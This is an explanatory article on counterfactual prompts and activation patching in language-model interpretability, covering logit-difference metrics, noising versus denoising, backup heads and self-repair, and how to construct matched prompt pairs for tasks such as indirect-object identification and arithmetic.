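# Counterfactual prompts in interpretability: replacing the task-bearing words while keeping the sentence fixed

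## What a counterfactual prompt is and what it is used for

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt that replaces the few words that set the task and keeps the rest of the sentence. Interpretability researchers, who study how a language model computes its output, run the model on both versions and compare what happens inside it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, favours the correct name over the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. The counterfactual version keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

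This change keeps the grammar, the length and the topic of a trip to a store, and a name should still come next, but it removes the repetition. John appears twice in the first sentence, so only Mary could be getting the drink. No name repeats in the second, so Alice and Bob are equally good answers. If some part of the model behaves differently on the two sentences, the cause must be either the repetition or the particular names used.

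The operative words are the words that set the task or its answer, which here are the names. The first sentence is the original prompt and the second is the counterfactual prompt, though many papers call them "clean" and "corrupted". A template is the fixed sentence pattern, with slots for names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and filled the slots at random.

### The parts of the model

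A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers between its input and its logits. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this list as a channel that all the layers share, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes transformers this way. The stream after any layer equals the representation of the input tokens plus everything the layers have added so far.

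Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. An activation is the set of numbers that a component produces while the model processes a particular prompt, such as the output of one head at the last token. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can replace one activation with another and let the rest of the computation continue.

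### Three runs

Activations on two different prompts will nearly always differ somewhere, and most of the differences may have no bearing on the answer. Activation patching tests whether a given one does, by carrying an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the same model:

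1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value from the first run.

Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the original and "The Colosseum is in" as the counterfactual. The second run should give "Rome". If the third gives "Paris", the single activation that the researcher carried over was enough to turn the answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head, or for every layer and position, and plots the effects. This direction, from original to counterfactual, goes by the name of denoising; the reverse, which puts counterfactual activations into the original run, is noising. (Some studies spoil the prompt with random noise instead of new words, but Barez and colleagues report that the replacement activations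 usually come from a run on an altered input.)

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a narrower edit than the three new names. In the original prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives away the bag, so the answer is "Mary". The counterfactual changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the answer "John". Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the changed name brought "Mary" back. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt without stopping at any word in between. The effect had to start at the changed name, the only difference before the first layer, and end at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment showed that it moved directly and abruptly between the two. Nanda warns that a plot of these results shows where information about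 the changed name is at each layer, but does not show what the model computes from it.

### Measuring the effect

Checking whether the answer flips is a crude test, because a component can contribute a good deal without tipping the result. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, or LD, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

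LD is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so at an LD of zero the names are equally probable. Wang and colleagues measured an average LD of 3.56 on their original prompts, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

The subtraction removes much of what the researcher does not want to measure. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves LD unchanged, so LD excludes components that only predict that a name comes next. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust LD most when several measures disagree. Their main objection to probabilities is that the same logit increase can have a large or small effect. Adding 2 to a logit, for example, may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. LD cannot distinguish a rise in the right answer's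 logit from a fall in the wrong answer's, so they advise looking at the separate logits too.

To compare components across prompts, researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_counterfactual) / (LD_original − LD_counterfactual)

Suppose LD is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the counterfactual, and 3 after patching one head. The effect is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The value is negative when the restored activation pushes towards the wrong name. An effect of 0.75 does not mean that the head produces three quarters of the preference by itself, because an activation from a late layer also carries the results of earlier layers, and the effects of separate patches need not add up to 1.

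The zero point depends on the counterfactual. Three unrelated names give the model little basis for favouring Mary or John, so we would expect an LD near 0. Nanda's edit reverses the preference, so LD might fall from 4 to −4. A patch that brings LD to 0 then scores 0.5, even though the model now favours neither name. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that, because the counterfactual run favours the wrong answer, a patch that simply damages the model can look like a partial recovery.

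A smaller problem is that some names are more common than others. Nanda reports that a constant term in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, compared with a total LD of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this bias. The scaled effect also removes it, because the same constant appears in all three LDs and cancels.

### Why not just delete a component?

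The more obvious experiment is ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and checking whether the answer gets worse. But any sentence sets off many processes at once. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with "The Colosseum is in", the activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that contributes to any of these can spoil the answer "Rome", so the experimenter learns that the component matters but not why.

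The experimenter can choose what to vary by choosing the second prompt. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" differ in language but concern the same building, so patching them in should locate where the model represents the language. Activations from "The Louvre is in" keep the language and the kind of question but change the landmark. Ending the prompt with "in the country of" instead of "in the city of" keeps the landmark but changes which fact about it the model has to supply. The three replacements pick out different components, even though the model is the same and the sentence is much the same each time.

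A counterfactual pair does not reveal how the model processes whatever the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which leader is named. It misses any component that contributes only "this is a political leader" or "the answer is a country", because those behave alike in both runs. Nanda says that his John and Mary pair, by design, likewise taught him nothing about how the model establishes that a name should come next. Studying that requires a pair in which the expectation of a name changes.

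### Origins

The idea of changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed is much older than language models. Phonologists have long used minimal pairs, such as "let" and "lit", to show that two sounds count as different in a language, because changing the vowel changes the meaning. Later researchers applied the same reasoning to whole sentences to test what language models have learned about grammar. Warstadt and colleagues built *BLiMP* (2019), an English benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, from templates that linguists had written. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Craig explored that grocery store" paired with the same sentence ending in "stores". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical version the higher log-probability per token.

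According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the two sentences in each of these tests need to match in length and in how common their words are, but the templates meant to match them often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Counterfactual prompts have the same difficulty. These earlier tests also measure only the model's output, so a pass does not show which components were responsible.

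A second line of work did the reverse of a counterfactual prompt, changing nearly everything except the grammar. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested whether recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, track grammatical number over a distance. A network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. So they replaced each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form, which turned "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" into "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network then had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find". Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, from 81.0% to 74.1% in English and from 94.7% to 80.8% in Hebrew. Meaning clearly helped the networks, but most of their success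 did not depend on it. The English figures rest on only 41 original sentences and their nonsense variants.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the same method to probes, small models trained to predict a property such as sentence structure from a larger model's activations. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which invented words replace many of the real ones. For one kind of probe, the share of grammatical links between words that it identified correctly fell by 15.4 points on average across three models. For BERT, one of the three, that share was still 20.4 points above a baseline with no access to context. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that the probes had been using meaning, which could not be detected in the earlier studies. They did not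 conclude that the models lacked grammar, since the probes might be at fault.

The step from comparing sentences to intervening inside the model came from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Part of the drug's total effect therefore runs through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators, like the aspirin. They gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", it was 31.5% to 2.4%, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio,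 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

They then split this up by component. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave one neuron the value it takes when the prompt has "man". This is activation patching in the noising direction. For the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. A researcher can run the same model on both sentences, whereas nobody in medicine can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. On a related set of sentences, in which they exchanged "she" for "he", changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Wang and colleagues, who later used the three-name sentences to trace the heads responsible for the choice between Mary and John, presented their patching technique as a generalisation of this analysis.

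## What the difference between two matched prompts can show

Comparing a model's runs on two matched prompts is a kind of subtraction. The shared sentence should contribute the same amount to both runs and cancel out, leaving the contribution of the task-bearing words. This works if the contributions of the sentence and the words add together; otherwise, part of the sentence's influence remains in the difference.

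Let g stand for the sentence structure and t for the operative words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For t, "absent" means that the replacement words are there instead. The output y, for instance the logit difference (LD), is then

y = a·g + b·t + c·g·t

The term a is what the structure contributes by itself, and b is what the words contribute regardless of the sentence. The last term, c, is an interaction, the extra amount added only when these words appear in this structure. The equation counts the output as zero when both are absent. It requires no other assumption about the model, because three numbers are enough to fit the three remaining combinations.

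A matched pair keeps g at 1 and changes t from 0 to 1. The output goes from a to a + b + c, so the difference is b + c. The structure's own contribution has gone, however large it was, but the interaction is still there. Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 2.5:

| | Replacement words (t = 0) | Operative words (t = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without this structure (g = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
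| In this structure (g = 1) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The words have an effect of 3 in this sentence and 0.5 outside it, so b is 0.5 and c, the extra effect they have in this sentence, is 2.5. The matched pair measures only the total, 3. The total would be the same if b were 3 and c were 0, in which case the words would have the same effect in every sentence. It can also be zero for words that have a large effect elsewhere, if c is negative and cancels b.

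We expect most of the effect in the prompts about Mary and John to be interaction. In a list of raffle winners such as "John, Mary, John", the second "John" is no reason to predict "Mary" next. The repetition determines the answer only because the sentence describes one person giving something to another. The experiment therefore measures the effect of repeating a name in a sentence about giving. To measure b, a researcher has to make the same edit in other kinds of sentences.

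### Components that cancel

The same subtraction can be applied to each component inside the model, where it can hide components the model needs. Invented numbers for Heimersheim and Nanda's pair of prompts, about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, show how completely it can hide them.

Let LD be logit("Germany") − logit("America"), and suppose LD = p·q. The component p indicates that the answer is a country and equals 1 on both prompts. The component q represents the leader's identity and equals 4 for Merkel and −4 for Biden. LD is therefore 4 on the Merkel prompt and −4 on the Biden prompt.

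Patching q from the Merkel run into the Biden run moves LD from −4 to 4, a full restoration. Patching p replaces a 1 with a 1, so LD stays at −4 and p scores zero. But setting p to 0 makes LD 0 on both prompts, so neither country gets a higher logit than the other, which shows that p is necessary for the answer even though patching it has no effect.

This does not depend on the product, because if a component has the same activation in both runs, patching it in either direction changes nothing and the score must be zero. A score of zero may therefore mean that the model does not use the component, or that it uses the component in the same way on both prompts. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a different pair. A pair that keeps Merkel but changes the question, so that the answer is no longer a country, would reveal the effect of p.

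### What each edit traces

Even a short sentence can be edited in many ways, and each edit cancels something different. Heimersheim and Nanda list several edits for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". The examples below give only the names, in order.

| Edit | Examples | What it traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one or more names but keep the pattern | John, Alice, John; Alice, Mary, Alice; Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents which names these are |
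| Make the other person the giver | John, Mary, Mary | The recipient's name and its position |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The recipient's name but not its position |
| Break the repetition | John, Mary, Alice; Alice, Mary, John | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Use three new names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components that matter for the task |

Comparing two rows can show more than either does alone. Making Mary the giver changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", and the recipient is now named first in the sentence instead of second. Swapping the names throughout also changes the answer to "John", but the recipient is still named second. A head that responds to only the first edit probably tracks the recipient's position rather than the name.

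Heimersheim and Nanda describe the third edit as moving the names while leaving the roles alone, but this does not quite fit their example, in which Mary becomes the giver. The order Mary, John, John fits the description, because the answer is still "Mary" and only her position has changed. This pair isolates position, but LD is about the same on both prompts. The usual scaled effect would therefore divide by a number close to zero, so the researcher has to look at the raw change in LD instead.

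They recommend small edits for exploration, because these narrow down what each component tracks. Confirming a proposed circuit (a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task) instead requires edits that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. The researcher replaces the activations of all components outside the circuit with counterfactual ones and checks that the model still gives the right answer. A small edit would make this test too easy, since most of those activations would hardly change.

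Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task being studied. They note that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name, rather than simply producing the correct name.

Suppose a head raises the logit of every name in the prompt. If the counterfactual replaces "Mary" with "Alice" and LD compares these two names, the head favours "Mary" on the original prompt and "Alice" on the counterfactual, so it counts as part of the mechanism. If LD instead compares "Mary" with "John", who are both in the sentence, the head raises both logits equally and no longer counts, even though the head and the original prompt are unchanged. The benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual for every item, to test all methods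 on the same task. Mueller and colleagues add that the choice of metric defines the task in the same way.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed how much the choice of counterfactual can change the results in a real model. They ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far LD fell when they replaced that head's activation with its counterfactual value. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for this task contains 26 heads, including four induction heads, which respond to repeated text. With three new names as the counterfactual, all four ranked in the top 26, and one of them came second. When the counterfactual exchanged the two names instead, none of the four ranked in the top 26, so a researcher who had tried only the exchange would have had no reason to suspect that these heads took part. Both prompts contain a repeated name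 when the names are exchanged, so we would expect the effects of heads that only register the repetition to cancel.

### Noising and denoising

The two directions of patching can give opposite results for the same component. Denoising tests whether an activation from the original run is sufficient to restore the behaviour in the counterfactual run, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour in the original run.

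Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two circuits, an AND and an OR. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C reaches the output. A component's value is 1 in its original state and 0 in its counterfactual state. C is 1 in the AND circuit only when A and B are both 1, and in the OR circuit when at least one of them is.

| Experiment | State of A and B | C in the AND circuit | C in the OR circuit |
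|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, no patch | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run, no patch | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise A and B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour because C needs both inputs. Denoising just one of them does nothing because the other is still in its counterfactual state, so only noising reveals A and B when they are patched one at a time. In the OR circuit, noising just one input does nothing because the other keeps C at 1. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so here only denoising reveals A and B. Patching C changes the output in both circuits and both directions.

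Whether a component is necessary or sufficient thus depends on the state of everything else. In the AND circuit, A is necessary when B is in its original state but not sufficient when B is in its counterfactual state. These results are consistent, but a researcher who doesn't know the circuit can't predict one from the other.

The equation from the beginning gives the same result with different letters. Let m be the state of the patched component and r the state of the rest of the model, again with 1 for original and 0 for counterfactual:

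y = a·r + b·m + c·r·m

Denoising changes m while r is 0, so it measures b, while noising changes m while r is 1, so it measures b + c. For the AND circuit, b = 0 and c = 1, so denoising gives 0 and noising gives 1. For the OR circuit, b = 1 and c = −1, so denoising gives 1 and noising gives 0. When the contributions simply add, c = 0 and both experiments give b.

Even when denoising one component restores the answer, earlier components may still be needed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising only the head or either word does not. The head still matters, because the neuron's saved activation comes from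 a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so the patch includes the head's result. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. To see which component depends on which word, a researcher can replace only "Nobel" in one set of prompts and only "Peace" in another.

Real models contain both patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that noising equals denoising plus an interaction in any transformer, and they calculated the interaction from four runs:

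c = LD_original − LD_denoised − LD_noised + LD_counterfactual

In GPT-2 small, for example, head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) is one of the name mover heads, which copy a name from the sentence into the prediction. Denoising it raised LD by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. The interaction was −2.281, so noising it lowered LD by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The nine heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern, with all nine in the top 26 by noising but only one by denoising. Restoring one of these heads in a sentence with three different names has little effect, because the other heads it works with have no repetition to act on.

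How far the two rankings diverge depends on the edit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, where 1 means the heads come in the same order. The correlation was 0.996 for a subject–verb agreement task, in which the edit changes one word between singular and plural, and 0.919 when the edit swapped the two names in the Mary and John prompts. With three new names it fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. So two studies using the same prompts and model could report quite different lists of important heads if one used noising and the other denoising.

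They also derived an upper limit for the interaction, which is the product of three quantities:

|c| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (curvature)

The two changes are how far the edit moves the component's output and how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. A small edit keeps both changes small, which explains why Vig and colleagues, who exchanged "she" for "he", found little difference between the directions. This is an argument for small edits, but they can also hide components. The edit that exchanged the names made noising and denoising agree, but it also hid the induction heads.

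Curvature depends on the model, and artificial test models have very little of it. Researchers often check their methods on transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from hand-written programs, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 in magnitude for any component or input. Recovering the right circuit in these models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions that cause difficulty in trained ones.

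### Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small and found that other heads, which had contributed little before, began to do the same job. They called these backup name mover heads. An OR circuit, by contrast, assumes that both components are active all the time. McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in 2023 and called it the "Hydra effect".

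The compensation is only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a factor of about 0.7 from work on the Hydra effect. If a component raises the right answer's logit by 2, other components make up about 1.4 when it is removed, and the experimenter measures a loss of 0.6. The component still has a measurable effect, but it now ranks below one that contributes 1 logit and has no backup. The backup is harder to find, because replacing it in the intact model may change almost nothing.

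Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they removed the name movers as a group and then measured the remaining heads again. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated this with counterfactual activations. With the name movers disabled, the noising effect of one backup, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of another, L11H2, went from −0.36 to +0.24, which means it had hurt the answer before and now helped it. But three of the heads on the original list of backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they do not seem to serve as backups, even though they behave like name movers.

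Replacing more heads can lower LD less, because groups of heads interact. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered LD by about 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped a little when the circuit was intact, since replacing them alone lowered LD by 1.44. Once the circuit had been replaced, they pushed towards the wrong name, so replacing them as well raised LD by 1.08. Adding up the effects of single heads would not have predicted this reversal.

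*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that most of what looks like heads repairing the damage from an ablation is an opposing effect that was present all along and disappears with the component it opposed. Suppose that one neuron adds 3 to the right answer and a later one always subtracts a third of that amount, so that together they contribute 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. An experimenter who knows that the first neuron writes 3 would conclude that something had repaired the missing 1, even though no component had switched on.

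Removing a component completely cannot distinguish this from a real backup, because it gives only a before and an after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, which they called the core, that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to

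activation = midpoint + λ · (original − counterfactual) / 2

where the midpoint lies halfway between the neuron's values on the two prompts. At λ = 1 the neuron has its original value, and at λ = −1 it has its counterfactual value, as in ordinary noising. At each step they measured how much a later component supported the right verdict. If that component were a backup that switches on after damage, its contribution should stay level and then rise. If it always opposes the core, its contribution should change steadily, along a line:

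contribution = own + γ·λ

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the line for true statements has an own term of −0.33 and a slope γ of −0.73. The neuron therefore lowers the right verdict by about 1.06 logits in the intact model and by 0.33 at the midpoint, and raises it by 0.40 when the core takes its counterfactual value. A researcher who measured only the two ends would see the neuron change from harmful to helpful.

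Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16. These proportions are weak evidence about models in general, because the components were chosen for having weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance at the half steps in between, depending on the model. That is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear. Straight lines between neighbouring measurements predicted the half steps better than the fitted lines did.

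Ahmad and colleagues also tested the Mary and John task, where they could not choose the components because Wang and colleagues already had. Of the ten heads in later layers than the core name movers, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head L10H7 had the largest slope, −0.89, seven times the next largest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, as a counterweight would. Five of the seven were backup name movers, but their slopes were small, from −0.13 to −0.02. Two other backup name movers did not respond measurably.

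The result makes self-repair less mysterious. The evidence is strong for L10H7 but weaker for the backups, whose slopes are so small, and ten heads in one small model are not enough to be conclusive. Ahmad and colleagues say their work does not rule out a component that is idle in the intact model and becomes active only after damage. Patching experiments are equally hard to interpret under both explanations, because noising one component at a time still understates how much it contributes.

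### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to the counterfactual theory of causation behind the experiments. The theory goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis made it precise in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. Philosophers have long known of cases where this test gives strange results.

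Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the counterfactual test neither rock made a difference. This is overdetermination, and it matches noising in an OR circuit. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. This is preemption, which is where Mueller places backup heads. Preemption is easier to investigate because a researcher who has found the active component can remove it and see what takes over, whereas in overdetermination there may be no first component to remove.

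Mueller notes that, as of 2024, researchers had documented preemption in language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so each makes a measurable difference. The search can miss components when the effect levels off and a second contribution adds almost nothing to the first. Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. The search would then keep missing the same kinds, which makes the omissions harder to accept in exchange for speed.

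A second puzzle is that the last step in a chain of causes may not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, component A may affect B, and B may affect the answer, even though changing A does not change the answer. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will leave out A, and B will seem to have no cause.

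Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for Pythia 70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. The circuit included a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. He reran the search, measuring that unit's activation instead of the difference between two answers. This time he found earlier units that detect particular numbers, then units for sequences of numbers, and then units for increasing sequences. The drawback is a longer list of units, some of which responded to numbers in citations and may have nothing to do with counting.

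The simplest remedy is to patch in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda also advise. Mueller would keep a component if removing it harms the behaviour or if inserting it produces it. This identifies both components of a simple AND or OR circuit. He also recommends more varied prompts, because two components that do the same thing on one narrow set of sentences may behave differently on another.

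Finding backup components takes a second search, after the important components have been found. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated this second search, which Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their method removes a set of components already known to be important, then ranks the others by how much their effects have grown. They argue that this extra step is unavoidable because measurements on single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The method recovered the known backups on the Mary and John task, and they also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

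That still requires a first set to remove. Without one, the researcher would have to test combinations, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Structure in the model may shorten the search. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extracted AND and OR gates from the circuit for this task. The AND gates nearly always joined components with different functions, while the OR gates usually linked functions in nearby layers. If that pattern holds for other tasks, it would be sensible to look for redundancy first in pairs of components from nearby layers.

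## How to build a matched pair, step by step

Most of the work is in writing the second prompt, because the edit determines which components a comparison can find. Suppose the first prompt is "What is the sum of 25 and 13?", whose answer is 38. Mueller and colleagues use the same question, with the numbers swapped, to illustrate the arithmetic task in their benchmark.

### Finding the operative words

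The researcher starts by stating the behaviour precisely enough to score it. "The model can do arithmetic" is too vague because it doesn't specify which calculations count or what the model has to output. Mueller and colleagues follow a definition from Stolfo and colleagues (2023), in which the model has to predict the result of an operation on two numbers of up to two digits. Using every pair of numbers with both addition and subtraction gives about 75,000 questions. The prompt must also end where the answer should begin. After a bare question mark, a model may well start a sentence with "The" instead of giving a number, so both prompts need to end with the same cue, such as "Answer:".

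The next step is to change one word at a time and see whether the answer changes.

| Edit | New question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "is" to "was" | What was the sum of 25 and 13? | 38 |
| "sum" to "difference" | What is the difference of 25 and 13? | 12 |
| "25" to "31" | What is the sum of 31 and 13? | 44 |
| "13" to "20" | What is the sum of 25 and 20? | 45 |

The operative words are "sum", "25" and "13", because changing any of them changes the correct answer. The experiment, however, depends on the answers the model actually gives. If the model still answers 38 when "difference" replaces "sum", the word for the operation is not operative for that model, and patching between the two prompts would be pointless because there is no change in the answer to explain.

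Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, estimated the importance of every token at once. They multiplied each token's embedding (the numbers that represent it at the model's input) by a gradient, which measures how quickly the output responds to small changes in that embedding. They then applied a softmax and counted a token as important if its share was above average, which means above one ninth for a nine-token prompt. They got similar results by patching the input tokens individually, but that test requires an existing set of counterfactual prompts.

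Editing one word at a time can mislead when the prompt contains the same information twice. Haklay and colleagues used Winobias, a test of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. One of its sentences is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", and they added "The pronoun she refers to the" after it. Changing only one "she" to "he" makes the prompt inconsistent, so the edit has to change both.

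### Three kinds of replacement

A replacement can change the answer, leave no definite answer, or keep the answer the same.

Changing the answer is the best way to find where the model represents a particular piece of information. Replacing "sum" with "difference" changes the answer from 38 to 12 but keeps the numbers the same, so the pair isolates the choice of operation. Replacing "25" with "31" changes the answer to 44 but keeps the operation the same, so the pair isolates the first number. In both cases the counterfactual prompt has its own correct answer, so the logit difference is easy to define. For the first pair, it is logit("38") − logit("12").

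"What is the price of 25 and 13?" has the same grammar but no definite answer. A replacement like this suits the broader question of which components take part in the arithmetic at all, because the model has no operation to carry out. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of counterfactual a "neutral" input, which preserves most of the original but removes the task-relevant information.

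But "price" changes more than the operation. It introduces money, so the model may predict a currency sign instead of a plain number. The question also makes little sense, because 25 and 13 don't have a price. A component that responds to shopping or to confusing questions could therefore show up alongside the ones that add. There is also no second correct answer to put in the logit difference, so one option is to compare "38" with the average logit of the other two-digit numbers.

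Replacements that keep the answer the same are useful controls. Replacing "sum" with "total" shows how much the activations change when only the wording does. "What is the sum of 26 and 12?" is a more informative control, because it changes both numbers but the result is still 38. Any component that responds to this edit carries information about the numbers, not only the result.

If each component carried just one piece of information, these edits would affect its activation as follows:

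| What the component carries | "sum" to "difference" | "25" to "31" | "sum" to "price" | "25 and 13" to "26 and 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
| The first number | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| The result | Changes | Changes | Changes, unless the model adds anyway | Same |

No single column separates all three. A component that responds to both "difference" and "31" could carry the result or combine the operation with the first number. The "26 and 12" control helps distinguish these possibilities because it changes that combination but keeps the result the same.

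Multiple-choice questions allow the same distinctions. Mueller and colleagues include one about the colour of a box, where the correct option is "D. brown". Their counterfactuals change the order of the options or the letters that label them. If brown moves from D to B, the correct letter changes but the colour does not, so the pair can separate components that choose the letter from those that identify the colour.

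The Winobias sentence is harder, because the correct answer and the stereotype can change separately. The doctor is the one with too many apples, but Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, chose the stereotypical answer for 64.8% of sentences of this kind and the correct one for only 34.5%. There are at least three reasonable edits:

| Edit | Correct answer | Stereotypical answer | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
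| None | doctor | nurse | 34.5% |
| "she" to "he" | doctor | doctor | 79.2% |
| Exchange the professions | nurse | nurse | 81.6% |
| Make both changes | nurse | doctor | 51.9% |

Changing the pronoun reverses the stereotype without changing the answer. Exchanging the professions does change the answer, but the stereotype attached to "she" stays the same. Haklay and colleagues warn that either choice would isolate only part of the mechanism, so they replaced activations with averages over all four kinds of sentence instead of choosing one counterfactual.

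### Matching the two prompts

The new word should have the same part of speech, grammatical number and length in tokens as the old one, and should fit the sentence about as well. "Price" and "sum" are both singular nouns, so the rest of the question can stay the same, whereas "prices" would require "are". "Difference" fits less well because people usually say "the difference between", not "the difference of", and changing the preposition would add a second edit. Using symbols avoids the problem, since "25 + 13 =" and "25 − 13 =" differ only in the operator.

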